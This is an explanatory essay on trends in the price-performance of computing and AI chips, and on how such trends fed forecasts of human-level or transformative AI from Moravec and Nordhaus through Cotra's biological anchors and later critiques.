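Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that growth in peak speed per dollar depended on the number format. Their data covered 102 data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025 by NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips. Peak speed per dollar grew by 41 percent a year for 16-bit numbers, doubling every 2.0 years, and by 31 percent a year for 32-bit numbers, doubling every 2.5 years. On chips with few circuits for 64-bit numbers, 64-bit speed per dollar took 14 years to double.

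Some of the 16-bit growth is a one-time gain. NVIDIA's data-centre chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. In 2017, NVIDIA added circuits specialised for the matrix arithmetic used in AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues count these gains as real progress for AI users, which seems fair, but they argue that number formats cannot keep getting shorter.

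They are more critical of NVIDIA's 2024 claim of a thousandfold gain in eight years. NVIDIA compared a 2016 chip performing 19 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers with a 2024 chip performing 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Going from 16 bits to 4 ordinarily multiplies speed by about four. The 2024 figure also includes a doubling that is available only when at least half the numbers are zero. Without these two changes, the gain is about 130-fold.

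The price data in this study are weak because Del Sozzo and colleagues found no reliable launch price for about a third of the chips and did not adjust for inflation. Their peak speeds assume a clock rate that a chip can hold only briefly. Per dollar, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its main memory also grew much more slowly than peak speed, at only 8 percent a year, and a higher peak speed does not help when a chip is waiting for data.

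### AI chips bought since 2023

Launch prices and specifications show what manufacturers offered but little about what customers bought. In 2026 Epoch AI published a series that weights 24 AI chips by buyers' quarterly spending on each from 2023 to 2025. To compare different number formats, it multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. On this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years.

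That is close to Nordhaus's post-war average, but it comes from only 12 quarters. Performance per dollar grew just 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, NVIDIA's new generation of chips. A line fitted to a flat stretch followed by a surge can be steeper than the overall rise. Epoch's figures rise by a factor of 2.5 from the first quarter to the last, or about 40 percent a year, which would put the doubling time at two years.

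The level also depends partly on how Epoch AI set its prices. It used sale prices for NVIDIA's chips. Google and Amazon mostly kept their own chips for internal use and rental, so Epoch AI priced those at what the two companies paid their manufacturing partners. This makes these chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

| Source | Hardware and period | Measure of speed | Doubling time of price-performance |
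|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 draft | Computers, 1940–2001 | Chained index | 1.6 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Computers, 1940s to early 2000s | MIPS; FLOP/s on LINPACK | 1.7 years; 2.3 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | Processors, 2000–05; 2005–15; 2015–22 | Benchmark programs | 1.5 years; 3.4 years; over 20 years (7.7 without one benchmark) |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 2006–15; 2015–22 | Peak, 32-bit | 2.1 years; 3.7 years |
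| Epoch AI, 2022 | GPUs, 2006–21 | Peak, 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre chips, 2007–25 | Peak, 32-bit; peak, 16-bit | 2.5 years; 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI chips bought in 2023–25 | Peak operations times bits | 1.7 years |

The two long GPU studies that hold the number format at 32 bits both find a doubling time of about 2.5 years. Of the two faster rates for AI chips, one comes from a shift to shorter numbers and the other from a short period with a large product change. AI developers did get those gains, but the gains are weak evidence that general-purpose computing has returned to its old pace.

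### Rising rents in 2026

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour, and some rents rose in the second half of 2026. In early September, the H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip of 2022, cost $3.28 an hour on one trading platform, 22 percent more than a month before, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Companies that could not get enough of the newest chips had apparently turned to older ones.

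The cloud company Nebius announced higher rates from 1 October, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's report *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The price of an H100 rose from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, and the price of a B300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, rose from $7.85 to $9.50. A dollar therefore bought 14 percent less time on an H100 and 17 percent less on a B300. Nebius also raised its charge for ordinary server memory by about 41 percent.

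How far rents have risen across the market is less clear. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 as the price in actual deals in mid-October and $3.53 as the median advertised rate, so the H100's September jump may not have lasted. The evidence of rising rents is firmer for newer chips. The B200, another Blackwell chip, rented for $6.75 an hour in early September, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts it at $9.52 in late November, though the two figures may come from different indexes.

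Rent is the market price of using a machine, which Nordhaus had to estimate as a user cost. He assumed that every machine loses a fixed share of its value each year, but an old chip can hold or gain value during a shortage. Epoch AI's series would miss most of this change even if it ran into 2026, because it gives nearly every chip a single purchase price for as long as it is on sale.

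## Using the price of computing to forecast AI

Moravec, Nordhaus and many later forecasters used the price of computing in much the same way. They chose a brain anchor, an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and a budget that someone might spend on a machine to match it. Then they extended the price trend until the budget would buy that much computing, and read off the date:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(brain anchor ÷ computing power the budget buys today)

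Extrapolating the price of computing gives the date at which the hardware for human-level AI becomes affordable. Human-level AI arrives on that date only if the software is ready by then and nobody has found a way to do it with less hardware.

### Moravec's forecast

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) based his anchor on the retina. Neuroscientists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying a signal about an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1 million × 10 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

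The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated its computing power at 100 million MIPS. This assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina. The estimate also allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He was counting on efficient programs that would imitate groups of a thousand neurons at a time.

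Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. He rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of that figure. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. Nobody has measured that fraction, so the check supports his figure only weakly.

Moravec chose a budget of $1,000 because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. AI programs typically had about 500 MIPS in 1998, so reaching 100 million MIPS would take 17.6 doublings. By his account, computing power had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, AI programs would reach 100 million MIPS in about 2033, 2024 and 2016, respectively. His forecast of the 2020s fits the 18-month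 rate, so he wasn't simply extending the fastest trend.

Moravec's history of AI also shows how much the budget matters. Computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the computing power available to AI programs stayed at around 1 MIPS. Laboratories moved from machines costing millions of dollars to $10,000 workstations, and the smaller budgets cancelled out the gains.

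### Nordhaus's forecast

Nordhaus ended his 2002 working paper with a section called "When Things Begin to Think". Citing Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he treated the brain as a machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That was about a million times the power of the best personal computers of the time and, by his conversion, about ten times Moravec's figure.

At 80 percent a year, a millionfold gain takes 23.5 years, so Nordhaus expected a machine with the brain's capacity to cost about $2,000 by 2025. He expected the price to reach $1 by 2035, but that doesn't follow from his growth rate. Ten years at 80 percent a year would cut the price by a factor of about 360, to $5.60. Getting to $1 would take until about 2038.

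Nordhaus expected supercomputers to match the brain much sooner, within six years. His forecast was about right for speed. At the speed and growth rate he reported in 2007, the fastest machine would pass one petaflop in late 2008.

The 2007 article omits most of this. Nordhaus remarked there that speculation about the future might seem inappropriate in a history journal. He kept one sentence on the subject, writing that at current rates computers "are approaching the complexity and computational capacity of the human brain". A footnote refers readers to Moravec and the working paper, but the article gives no date or price.

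### Checking the forecasts against 2025 prices

According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips by the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second (peak speed times bits per operation). A petaflop of 16-bit arithmetic is 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second, so the chips alone would cost about $11,400. Moravec's 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,100 if one instruction counts as one 16-bit operation.

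American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1998 and 2025, and rose by about 80 percent between 2002 and 2025. Moravec's $1,000 was therefore worth about $2,000 in 2025 money, and his forecast passes. Nordhaus's $2,000 was worth about $3,600, so the hardware cost about three times what he predicted. At the recent rate of improvement, 49 percent a year, his forecast was about three years too early.

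Both results are better than the slower trends since 2006 would suggest. In 2002 Nordhaus put the price of personal computing at roughly $1,000 to $3,000 per billion FLOP/s, or at least $1 billion for a petaflop. A fall from there to $11,400 in 2025 means that price-performance doubled about every 1.3 years, faster than in any of the long GPU series. Much of the difference is probably because the 2002 figure is for whole, general-purpose computers, while the 2025 figure is for specialised chips running at peak speed on lower-precision numbers.

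Numerical precision alone can change the conclusion. Using 32-bit numbers at least doubles the cost, to $2,300 or more for Moravec's level, which is slightly over his budget. Using 8-bit numbers instead halves it, to $5,700 for Nordhaus's petaflop. The cost doubles again if a program runs the chips at only half their peak speed, and neither figure includes the rest of the computer. Buyers also can't purchase a small slice of a data-centre chip, and a whole H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025.

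Moravec distinguished specialised from general computing power, rating Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only about 1,000 MIPS for anything else. An AI chip's rating for matrix multiplication is specialised in the same way, so treating it as 100 million MIPS of general computing favours both forecasts. On that assumption, Moravec was right about the price and Nordhaus was too optimistic by a factor of a few.

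### How much the date can move

Small differences in the doubling time have large effects over a long forecast. The table uses Nordhaus's long-run rate, the rate Epoch AI found for GPUs, and the slower rate Bergal estimated in 2019 for GPUs at 32-bit precision.

| Doubling time | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 years (Nordhaus) | 5 years | 16 years | 32 years |
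| 2.5 years (Epoch AI) | 8 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| 4.4 years (Bergal) | 15 years | 44 years | 88 years |

A forecaster in 2002 who, like Nordhaus, needed a millionfold gain would have predicted it for the 2030s using the first rate and for around 2090 using the last.

The choice of anchor can matter even more. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace 2015) converted Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and found that this much computing cost about $3 an hour. It had been cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker since about 2009. Grace wrote that if Moravec was right, and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It had not begun, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong.

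Other anchors gave very different prices. Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second came to about $1,000 an hour. Sandberg and Bostrom considered simulations at several levels of detail, and the three that experts at their workshop found most plausible came to $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. Grace calculated that these would reach $100 an hour in 2027, 2043 and 2055 if prices fell tenfold every four years. The lowest and highest anchors are 38 doublings apart, which is about 60 years even at Nordhaus's rate.

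Grace also questioned Moravec's budget of $1,000. A machine that lasts three years and replaces a $50-an-hour worker is worth about $1 million, so she saw no reason for buyers to wait until the price fell that far. She estimated that the larger budget brings his forecast date forward by a bit over a decade.

### Nordhaus on the singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, Nordhaus estimated the brain's speed at about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a thousand times his 2002 figure, and expected supercomputers to reach it by 2017. That date seems to rest on an error in the speed of the fastest machine in 2015. He gives 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but his growth rate and earlier data imply 3.4 × 10¹⁶, which would move the date to about 2021.

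Nordhaus mainly asked whether cheap computing would set off a singularity, which he defined as economic growth of more than 20 percent a year. He looked in American data for signs that information was replacing other inputs and products. Five of his seven tests came out negative, including the one on consumer spending. In the other four, productivity growth did not accelerate between 1949 and 2014, wage growth slowed after 2000, the price of capital goods did not start falling faster relative to wages, and the stock of capital did not grow faster than output.

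The two positive tests pointed to a distant date. Capital's share of income had risen by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. In his model, growth passes 20 percent a year when that share reaches about 80 percent. At the recent pace, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital, such as software and computers, was also becoming a larger part of the capital stock, but would take more than a century to dominate it.

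These tests are better at detecting a singularity that has begun than at predicting one. An acceleration would by definition depart from the linear trends that Nordhaus extrapolated. Machines could also match people at many tasks well before the effects appeared in national statistics. His results are therefore compatible with an early date for human-level AI, though they are evidence against the idea that cheaper computing had already started to transform the economy by 2014.

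### From running a brain to training a model

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, estimated when someone could afford the computation to train transformative AI (TAI). TAI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec and Nordhaus had priced a machine that could run at the brain's speed, but training such a system takes far more computation than running it. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, which would take one of Nordhaus's petaflop machines about three years.

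Cotra used six weighted anchors. Some started from the brain's computing power and varied the length of the tasks the system had to learn, from seconds to years. Another was the total computation animal brains had performed over the course of evolution. The combined estimate spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. She then projected hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and the largest sum anyone would spend on training, and arrived at a median date of 2052.

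She assumed that hardware price-performance would double every 2.5 years from around 2025. In the passage that Epoch AI quotes, she compares this rate with Moore's law and with a slower trend from 2008 to 2018, but doesn't mention Nordhaus. His series therefore seems to have had little direct influence on her rate, though it may have reached her through AI Impacts' work. From 2025 to 2052, her rate multiplies price-performance by 1,800, while his long-run rate would multiply it by about 120,000.

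### Can a hardware trend date AI?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written partly as an imaginary argument with Moravec. He starts with Moravec's 1988 forecast that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would perform 10 trillion operations per second. The hardware arrived early, but strong AI did not arrive with it. Nordhaus's figures show the fastest supercomputer at 7 trillion FLOP/s in 2001 and far past 10 trillion by 2006.

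Yudkowsky argues that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Only the first follows a steady trend, and not knowing either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast. He also doesn't think the brain's computing power is a natural threshold. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and the brain compensates by running many processes at once, while a chip can perform billions of steps in sequence. A skilled designer could therefore build a mind that uses less computation than the brain, while an unskilled one might need far more.

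Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of Cotra's report, which was to bound the date of transformative AI rather than pinpoint it. If brute-force training with known methods would be affordable by some year, transformative AI would probably arrive by then, and researchers might well find a cheaper route first. This is a more defensible use of a price trend, but the bound holds only if the anchors are high enough. Yudkowsky had already argued in his dialogue that researchers who don't know how to build AI could need more computation than the anchors allowed.

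So far, both men look partly right. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compared Cotra's assumptions with later data and found that she had been close on hardware prices and spending. But she had expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30 percent a year, and it improved by about 200 percent. Because of this and a smaller error in the growth of physical computing, she forecast that effective computing for training (computation adjusted for better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. AI improved through the kind of training Cotra had described, but much sooner, and her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Yudkowsky had said could not be predicted from a hardware graph.

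Cotra acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68 percent a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly, as they could for a simple benchmark. Later work suggested that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where more of the easy gains remain.

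### Spending and algorithms

Effective computing for training is roughly the product of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency, so its yearly growth factor is roughly the product of theirs. A price series such as Nordhaus's covers only price-performance.

Falling hardware prices may now be the least important source of AI progress. The amount of computing a dollar buys grows by 49 percent a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves much faster, about sixfold a year. At those rates, one year of better algorithms gives the same gain as about four and a half years of cheaper chips. With no increase in spending, a thousandfold gain would take 17 years from hardware prices alone and just over three years from the two together.

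The sixfold figure is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely between tasks, and the Astral Codex Ten comparison uses a threefold rate. But even a threefold gain equals almost three years of hardware gains. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that cheaper hardware still helps indirectly by letting researchers run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

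Some forecasting models still include a hardware trend. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines price-performance with investment and algorithmic progress, much as Cotra's model did. It replaces the brain anchor with an estimate from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computation used to train it.

Other forecasters rely more on what AI systems can already do. The evaluation group METR measures how long the tasks that AI can complete take a person. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has guessed that AI could seriously speed up its own development once it can handle tasks that take a person a few weeks to a few months. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. The update's forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the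 best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by 49 percent a year, the price of computing falls by only about a third in a year, so it has little effect on a forecast that short.
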